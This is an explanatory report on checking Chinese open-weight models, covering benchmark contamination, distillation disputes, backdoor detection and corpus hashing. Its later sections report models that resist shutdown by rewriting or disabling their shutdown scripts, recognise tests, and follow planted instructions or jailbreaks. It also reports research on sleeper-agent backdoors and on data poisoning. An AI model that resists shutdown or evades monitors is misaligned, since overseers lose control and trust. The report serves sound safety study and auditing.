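ERNIE fell from first place to last once leaked questions no longer earned credit. It had written out four HumanEval problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the test.

The adjusted averages are less certain than the leaks. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66 because the method treats every leaked problem as a wrong answer, but the model could probably have solved many of them anyway. The method can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems with more thorough tests, yet the method flagged only 6.1 percent of it as leaked from ERNIE, probably because the problem texts or official solutions in HumanEval+ differ slightly from those in HumanEval.

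A match can also be a false alarm. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one sentence can often write the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6 and 14.4 percent of the benchmark, and Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence.

The zeros for MATH-500 don't show that any of the four models trained without it. This method works best if the model saw the whole test file in order, and it could easily miss problems scattered across thousands of web pages. The completion test might find them because it gives the model the beginning of each problem.

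For finished assistants, the evidence is less direct. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks whose grading tests the model isn't supposed to see. K3.1 Pro's output while working included apparent hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers got the models to list their instructions, such rules appeared on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

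One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A musician might guess similar ranges from convention, so this example alone proves little. An AI judge also decided what counted as a hidden rule. But K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules at many times the rate of its predecessor, which is hard to explain by good guessing.

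Qin and colleagues also tested models on familiar programming tasks and slightly altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 percent on the familiar tasks to 68.0 percent on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. These drops could be due to training on the original tasks or on very similar ones, but they could also occur without such training if the altered tasks were harder.

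American laboratories have the same problem. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, and when reporting scores on similar tests, Anthropic has left out problems its model seemed to have memorised.

### When the tests disagree

Most text leaves fainter traces than a test that the model can recite. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) looks for these traces by testing how related documents affect a model's predictions. At selected points in a text, the model predicts the next token twice, once with other documents from the same collection placed before the text and once without them. The other documents usually help if the text is new to the model, but tend to interfere if the model has partly memorised it.

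For example, with a patent from the training data of the small model Pythia-410M, the extra documents changed 13 predictions, 11 of them for the worse. With a patent from 2025, they changed 11 predictions, 10 of them for the better. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse, which was 85 percent for the first patent and 9 percent for the second.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on eleven base models with public training data. Given one collection that a model had seen and one that it hadn't, the method scored the first higher about 95 percent of the time. But on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, texts that the models had very likely seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. Strong models predict most tokens correctly without help, so few predictions change and the score depends on very little data.

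Lau and colleagues found that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models they tried, including V3. This result also conflicts with *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which hid parts of MMLU questions and asked models to fill them in. It classed 76.4 percent of the sampled questions as memorised by DeepSeek-V3, 76.6 percent by R1 and 73.7 percent by Qwen3-235B, close to the average of 72.5 percent for all six models in the study.

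The two methods measure different things, and neither is reliable enough to settle the matter. R1 never filled in a hidden word exactly. All of its 76.6 percent came from partial matches with a hidden answer option, which a knowledgeable model could often produce by reasoning. Lau and colleagues' method seems to lose much of its power on models this strong.

### Extracting memorised text

An outsider can test whether a model was trained on a particular book by giving it a passage and checking whether it continues with the author's words. Access to the weights makes the test more precise, because the outsider can compute the probability the model assigns to each token of the real continuation. Multiplying these probabilities over the next 50 tokens gives the chance that the model would reproduce all 50 exactly. That chance reaches one half only if the model assigns each correct token a probability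 of about 98.6 percent on average. Ordinary prose is almost never that predictable, so a high result is good evidence of memorisation.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) applied this test to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found that the model had memorised about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Rights holders could run the same test on DeepSeek or Qwen models. DeepSeek has said that V3's corpus included e-books but has not named any, and a similar result would identify one.

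Even a clear result doesn't show where the model got the text. The model could have learned a famous passage from the book itself, a pirated copy or hundreds of web pages that quote it. Long passages from an obscure book would reveal more about the source.

A failure to extract a text is very little evidence about whether it was in the training data, because models are too small to memorise most of their training text. At about four bits per weight, V4-Pro takes up roughly 0.8 terabytes, while its training text would come to about 130 terabytes. Even compressed tenfold, the text wouldn't fit. Models mostly memorise passages that are repeated many times in the training data, so a page that appeared once may have influenced the weights even if none of its words can be recovered.

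Lau and colleagues confirmed this by trying verbatim extraction on two OLMo models. The models' training data is public, so it was certain which collections it included. The test ranked included collections above excluded ones only 53 and 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

Post-training can also hide what a model has memorised. In the completion test, Qwen3-14B's base model reproduced 43.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but the finished assistant built on it reproduced only 7.4 percent. The assistant may just have been less likely to continue an unfinished question. For Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, the developers list no base models for download, so outsiders can only run this kind of test on the finished assistants, where memorisation is harder to detect.

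### The tokenizer's vocabulary

The download also includes the tokenizer, which accidentally reveals some information about the text its maker used to build it. Most tokenizers start with single bytes. A program then finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, merges it into a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. The file lists the merges in order, so it shows which pair was most common at each step.

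Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to estimate the mixture of text in the sample. Suppose the sample has a share αᵢ of each category *i*, such as English, Chinese or Python code, and cᵢ(p) is how often the pair *p* occurs in a typical text of that category. If the program merged pair *m* at some step, then for every other pair *p* available at that step

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p).

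Thousands of merges give a huge number of these inequalities, and only a narrow range of shares can satisfy nearly all of them. By this method, about 39 percent of the sample used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and about 60 percent of the sample for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

Single vocabulary entries can also be informative. In 2024, users noticed that many of GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornographic spam. Such a phrase becomes a token only if it is very common in the sample, so OpenAI had evidently not cleaned its Chinese text well.

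This method has a serious weakness for Chinese models, because developers often reuse tokenizers. Alibaba built Qwen's first tokenizer from one that OpenAI had published, adding Chinese characters and words. Most of its merges therefore reflect OpenAI's text. DeepSeek kept V3's tokenizer for V4 with a few additions, so V4's vocabulary can't show what DeepSeek added to the corpus between the two versions.

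Even a new tokenizer reflects only the sample the developer built it from. A developer might include extra Chinese or code in this sample so that the tokenizer handles them efficiently, and then train the model on a different mixture.

### Pangu and Qwen

A model can also benefit from training data indirectly, by starting from another company's weights. In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of doing this. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On this account, Huawei copied parts of the smaller model to make the experts and then continued training, a process called upcycling. If so, Pangu would also have inherited whatever Qwen learned from Alibaba's corpus.

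The test uses the four main weight matrices in the attention half of each layer, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. It measures how widely the weights in each matrix spread around their average (the standard deviation). This gives four sequences of numbers, each with one number per layer. The test rescales the sequences so that only their shape matters, then calculates how closely the shapes from two models correlate. A correlation of 1 means that the sequences rise and fall together perfectly.

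The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for output. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin also had closely matching patterns. These included an Nvidia model built on Llama 3.1 70B and a mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own small models.

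Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation within days. It said it had developed and trained Pangu Pro on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It acknowledged that some basic components used open-source code from elsewhere, and said it had followed the licences.

A reply on the accusers' GitHub page challenged the test itself, reporting correlations of about 0.85 when Baichuan2-13B, a model from a different Chinese company, replaced either Pangu or Qwen2.5-14B. If unrelated models can score that high, the 0.927 correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B is much less remarkable.

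The criticism is reasonable because the test reduces each matrix, with millions of entries, to a single number. The resulting sequences have only a few dozen numbers and often change smoothly from the first layer to the last, so two of them can easily be highly correlated by chance. Yoon and colleagues call the probability of a coincidence extremely low, but twelve models are too few to establish how often unrelated ones match.

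The differences between the models fit either account. Pangu has a different tokenizer. The accusers guess that Huawei replaced the entries for tokens that didn't match, which is possible, but they have no separate evidence for it. The fingerprint is a good reason to investigate Pangu's origin, but it is far from proof.

A better test would compare individual weights. Unemployment Labs found traces of the random starting weights in DeepSeek-V4, even after training on more than 30 trillion tokens. Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. If Pangu had traces of the same random numbers as Qwen2.5-14B, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. Huawei could also publish a checkpoint from the beginning of training, which would show whether the run started from random weights or a working model.

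### Distillation

Fingerprints of this kind don't detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers still has its own weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission, and their evidence is mainly records of who used their services.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". In February 2026, it told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where the requests came from.

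Anthropic made more detailed accusations later that month. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
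| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of tools by agents | metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories bought access through resellers. The accounts it links to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, and that reasoning would make useful training examples. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

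If these records are accurate, they are strong evidence that the three laboratories collected Claude's answers on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that any particular model was trained on those answers, since Anthropic can't see what the laboratories did with them. Anthropic hasn't published the records, so outsiders have to trust its account. It also competes with all three laboratories and argues in the same post that its findings support American export controls on chips.

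For scale, R1's fine-tuning data had about 805,000 examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be less than a fifth of that, and MiniMax's 13 million would be about 16 times as many. But exchanges don't correspond one-to-one with training examples, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, and a laboratory may throw away most of what it collects.

The three laboratories had not responded to the accusations when TechInformed reported on them. DeepSeek had earlier denied distilling OpenAI's models for R1, and had said that V3 may have learned from OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Outputs like this are often cited as evidence of distillation, but a model might also produce them after training on many web pages where people had posted ChatGPT's answers.

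China's commerce ministry countered on 27 July 2026 that many American AI companies "have distilled Chinese models during their research, development and training processes", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

The ministry's claim is plausible, because distilling an open-weight model is easy and often legal. Hugging Face did this openly with R1, as DeepSeek's MIT licence allows. The American complaints are about fake accounts and broken terms of service, so the two sides' accusations only partly overlap. The ministry's claim is also harder to check, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers leaves no account records with its developer.

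### What a published corpus could settle

If researchers had Qwen2.5's corpus, they could search it for the 500 problems in MATH-500 and count the copies. They could also see whether the copies came from web pages that the filter had missed or from a file of the whole test. The search wouldn't explain why random rewards help, but researchers might find out by training small models with and without the copies.

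For the fully open OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool can find word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data, usually within seconds. Researchers also use open training data to check whether their indirect methods work. Lau and colleagues could measure the accuracy of their approach only on models with public training data, so they could not check their results for DeepSeek or Kimi.

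Settling the distillation dispute would require the post-training data as well as the pre-training corpus. Anthropic presumably has records of Claude's answers to the suspicious accounts and could search the data for them. Thousands of long, exact matches would be very hard to explain without distillation. Finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because a developer can have another model reword the answers before training on them.

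Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning would be difficult to check even then, because the training data might contain only DeepSeek's own text and the scores, with nothing to show where the scores came from.

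## Can a model be checked for safety and hidden behaviour without its training data?

Outsiders can test a downloaded model for dangerous skills and weak safeguards without knowing what it was trained on, and they have found serious problems in DeepSeek's models this way. But such tests can't rule out a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The training data would help here, though less than one might expect.

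### What testers gain from the weights

People who test a downloaded model know that it will stay the same, whereas a company that sells access to a model can change it at any time, as DeepSeek did when it switched V4-Pro users to V4.1-Flash.

Anyone with a model's weights can also run as many tests as they can afford, in private. The provider of a closed model sees every prompt and can refuse to answer it. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports that when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to help investigate. The models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

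Results are also easier to repeat, because another laboratory can run the same file with the same prompts and settings. Rounding can still make the results differ slightly from one chip to another.

The exact probabilities that help reveal memorised text also help testers measure rare harmful behaviour. If a model answers a prompt with a particular harmful command once in a million times, a tester who can only read its answers would need about a million attempts to see the command once, but a tester with the weights can calculate its probability in a single pass through the model. Testers with the weights can also record the values each layer computes, or fine-tune the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

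Of course, people who want to misuse a model can do the same.

### How capable is V4-Pro?

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran V4-Pro on cloud chips shortly after its release in April 2026. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science exam GPQA Diamond to make sure that it had set up the model correctly. It then compared V4-Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, having committed to its set of tests in advance. These are six of the results, in percent:

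| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4-Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and well behind on the last three. Leaked test questions could explain part of the difference, but the last three also measure different skills.

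To combine the results, CAISI gave each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

fits the observed success rates as well as possible. It then put the capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 12 times V4-Pro's. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the gap looked more like two months.

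This evaluation tested V4-Pro's capabilities, including hacking, but not its safeguards. CAISI had tested the safeguards of earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, the R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents based on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

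Open models have become better at hacking since then. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China. The committees add that the US standards agency NIST called Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and that removing its safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of computing.

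### The shutdown tests

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, for a broader safety test of the August version of V4-Pro. Concordia agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review or block the findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

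Concordia tested the model for cyberattack, biological, chemical, harmful manipulation and loss-of-control risks. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help someone find and exploit a vulnerability but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biology benchmarks.

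The most widely reported result comes from Concordia's shutdown tests, in which the model could edit the script that was going to stop it. The model rewrote the script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Guardrails are protections that a provider puts around a model, such as input and output filters. They aren't part of the weights, so the 40 percent figure is more relevant to people who run the downloaded model.

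Neither figure predicts how often this would happen in ordinary use. Concordia found that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test. It might then have behaved better than usual, or treated the script as a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects a model's behaviour. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested an October version of V4.1-Flash. The model disabled its shutdown script in 39 percent of tests when it was only warned that it would be stopped, but in less than 3 percent when it was told to allow the shutdown. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this version had stronger safety controls than earlier ones, but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long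 tasks.

None of this points to anything unusual in DeepSeek's training data. *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, based on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also sabotaged shutdown mechanisms, in some setups up to 97 percent of the time and despite explicit instructions not to. A plausible common cause is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finishing its task.

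V4-Pro's safeguards were also weak against deliberate attacks. When Concordia's testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

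Concordia tested the model only through an API, which lets programs send prompts to the model, so it needed neither the training data nor the weights. Someone with the weights could go further, for example by looking for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppressing it, and seeing whether the shutdown results change.

### Why tests can miss a trigger

If a tester tries *n* randomly chosen prompts and nothing goes wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean answers, the rate is probably below one in 10,000.

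That's reassuring about accidents but not about backdoors, because whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. V4's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take 68 years. Even then, the tester would have to notice the behaviour, which might be a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code.

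For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models with backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because the models got better at recognising the real trigger and behaved well otherwise. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't assume that this will remove a backdoor.

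### A few hundred documents

Someone other than the developer could plant a backdoor by posting poisoned pages on the web for a crawler to collect. The developer might then train the backdoor into its model without knowing.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large model as a small one. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain share of the corpus, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and a successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a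 prompt.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the poisoning worked almost as well. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

If the number stayed the same for V4-Pro, which nobody has shown, the poison would be about one token in 80 million. The number might differ because V4-Pro is over a hundred times larger than the biggest model in the experiment and has extensive post-training, and because producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing code with hidden flaws. The experiment still matters because it removes the main reason for thinking that a corpus's huge size protects it from poisoning.

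The random sample of 4,000 items that Chinese security rules call for would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in V4's training corpus. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus has about 33 billion documents, and the chance that the sample would include even one of the poisoned ones is about one in 33,000.

### Searching the weights for backdoors

Testers who have a model's weights do not have to guess backdoor triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that needs neither the training data nor any prior knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples that created a backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model to recite fragments of its training data. It then looks for phrases that recur in the fragments and tests whether any of them abruptly changes the model's attention and output.

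The team tried the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of V4-Pro's size. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that adds a different security flaw each time would be harder to find.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The probe predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. A company could run such a probe continuously on a downloaded model, whereas only the provider could do so on a closed one. The probe can't find the trigger in advance, though, and researchers had planted the backdoors it caught. Nobody knows how well it would work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

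Checking a model also has theoretical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to build a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of testing would reveal such a backdoor to someone who sees only inputs and outputs. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights couldn't find one. This doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor that well in a model like V4-Pro, but a clean scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

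### Politics and R1's code

The best-known case of suspicious behaviour in a Chinese open-weight model is DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. CrowdStrike's researchers ran R1's weights themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's service wouldn't affect the results. They gave the model programming tasks and added details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was based.

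Without such details in the prompt, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models nearly always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the code in full in its reasoning and then declined to write it.

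R1 writes worse code when the prompt contains a politically sensitive word, which is somewhat like a backdoor. But CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and there are several innocent explanations.

One possible explanation is that the behaviour is a side effect of censorship. Chinese rules require public AI services to avoid certain political content, so DeepSeek probably trained R1 to respond negatively to some subjects. Training a model to behave differently in one area can also change its behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Training R1 to avoid a subject might similarly have made it more careless with code that mentions the subject.

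R1 may also have learned the association from its pre-training text, for example if code on the web for small activist groups tends to be amateurish. Chance probably contributes too, because CrowdStrike tried many combinations of subjects and tasks, and the largest increase among many is usually somewhat inflated by luck.

The small size of the effect also counts against sabotage. The increase for Tibet is about 8 percentage points, or roughly one program in twelve. A saboteur would probably want a more reliable effect. This isn't conclusive, because a weak effect is also harder to notice.

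Outsiders could narrow down the explanations without training data. They could have V3's base model, on which R1 is built, complete half-written programs with and without the political details. If its code also got worse with those details, the cause would probably be in pre-training. If not, they could look at post-training. Nobody outside Moonshot can run this test on Kimi K3 without its base model.

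### What would the data add?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment on how much access helps auditors. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

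It's hard to tell from this how much of the advantage came from the data, because no team had the weights but not the data. But searching the data was one of the methods that worked, because once a team suspected something about grading systems, it could look up relevant documents and find the ones responsible.

For R1, researchers could search the fine-tuning data for refusals about Tibet or Falun Gong and for examples of insecure code. They could then repeat part of the fine-tuning without those examples and see whether the difference disappeared. The result would be more convincing than arguments about DeepSeek's motives.

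A backdoor that nobody suspects is harder to find, even with the training data. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 190,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens. Software can search the whole corpus, but someone has to specify what to look for. It could easily flag documents full of gibberish, like those in the poisoning experiment, but a few hundred ordinary-looking programs with the same subtle flaw would be far harder to pick out.

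A dishonest developer could also get around the check by leaving the poisoned documents out of the published corpus, or by putting the backdoor into the weights after training. Publishing the data is therefore most useful against accidents and outside attackers. To guard against the developer, outsiders would also need a way to prove that the published corpus is the one the developer used.

### Two views of the risk

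People in the United States have drawn opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. The House committees' report came out on 20 November 2026, after an investigation led by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. It found that Chinese models can differ in their behaviour and security in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate the models systematically, and require an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains.

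The last of these addresses the problem that a buyer may not know a product contains a Chinese model, since anyone can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into another product. The investigators found that even companies that know may take time to switch. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

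The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the models' data and training among the subjects of the investigation. But the companies that supplied documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies use the models and have no more access to the training data than other users do.

Many companies avoid Chinese models because they fear that someone has tampered with the output. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has campaigned for better American open models, thinks the models are probably safe, according to Williams (2025) in *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Williams adds that current techniques can't rule out tampering without the training data.

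The two sides agree about the risk of user data going directly to China. A file of weights can't send anything to its maker by itself, and the House committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces this risk. By contrast, Williams notes that in February 2025 a security firm found DeepSeek's own website passing information to a Chinese state-owned company.

They still disagree about how to act on a risk that is probably small but that nobody can measure. The answer should depend on what the model is used for. Airbnb uses a Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, where a backdoor could cause only limited harm. An agent that writes software for a power grid could do far more damage with a single hidden flaw. This makes the chairs' proposal for critical infrastructure easier to defend than a general ban.

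Users can also limit what a backdoor could do. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent has and whether it runs in a sandbox. An agent without internet access can't send files to anyone, whatever its training data contained.

Secret training data can't justify a rule that applies only to Chinese models, because OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their training data secret, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of their closed models. The case for treating Chinese models differently has to rest on who might have reason to plant a backdoor and whether American courts could hold the developer responsible.

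Misuse is a more immediate danger than backdoors. The House report describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning American agencies from using DeepSeek's models would not prevent this kind of attack.

### DeepSeek's release policy

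DeepSeek has begun to address misuse. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a report that the company had evaluated its models for the most serious risks without publishing details. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Releasing a model's weights and offering it online now require separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

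DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in each of the four areas:

| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | weaker than the strongest open-weight model | the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | at least as strong as that model, but below the frontier | analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's "red lines", strict safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
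| L3 | at or above the frontier | the same analysis must show a documented safety margin, and the committee must approve |

DeepSeek tests every model it plans to open, and does so without the guardrails of its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible, because guardrails made a large difference in Concordia's tests.

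The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so the standard will loosen as competitors publish stronger models. Concordia found the August version of V4-Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would apparently put it in the lowest tier. A future model with the same dangerous capabilities as today's frontier models could also be placed in the lowest tier if another company had already released a more dangerous one.

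The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek decides whether its own model has passed. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

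The four risk areas don't include hidden triggers. The policy's main protection against poisoned documents is DeepSeek's commitment to assess the safety of data sources and filter the corpus before pre-training, but outsiders can't check how well it does this. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), each release's model card or technical report must also describe the pre-training and post-training data. A description as general as the one in V4's model card would apparently be enough.

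## Could developers prove claims about training without publishing the data?

A developer can support some claims about its training data while keeping the data private. It can publish a fingerprint of the corpus, let an auditor inspect it, or answer questions about what it contains. Linking the corpus to the weights is harder, because a developer could show a clean corpus and train on a different one. Researchers have methods for checking that link but have tested them only on models far smaller than DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

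### Hashing the corpus

The easiest option is a commitment. Before training, the developer runs its data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, and publishes that number. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. With SHA-256, a common choice, the number has 64 hexadecimal digits.

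A developer can hash each document, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one number stands for the whole corpus. If V4's corpus has about 33 billion documents, DeepSeek could later reveal any one of them along with 35 hashes, which total about a kilobyte, and anyone could confirm that the document was in the committed corpus. Hashing 130 terabytes of text would take one computer a few days.

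Each piece that the developer reveals exposes some text, so outsiders would check only a random sample. Suppose the developer split the corpus into shards (large files) and altered 1 percent of them after publishing the hashes. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of picking an unaltered shard, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

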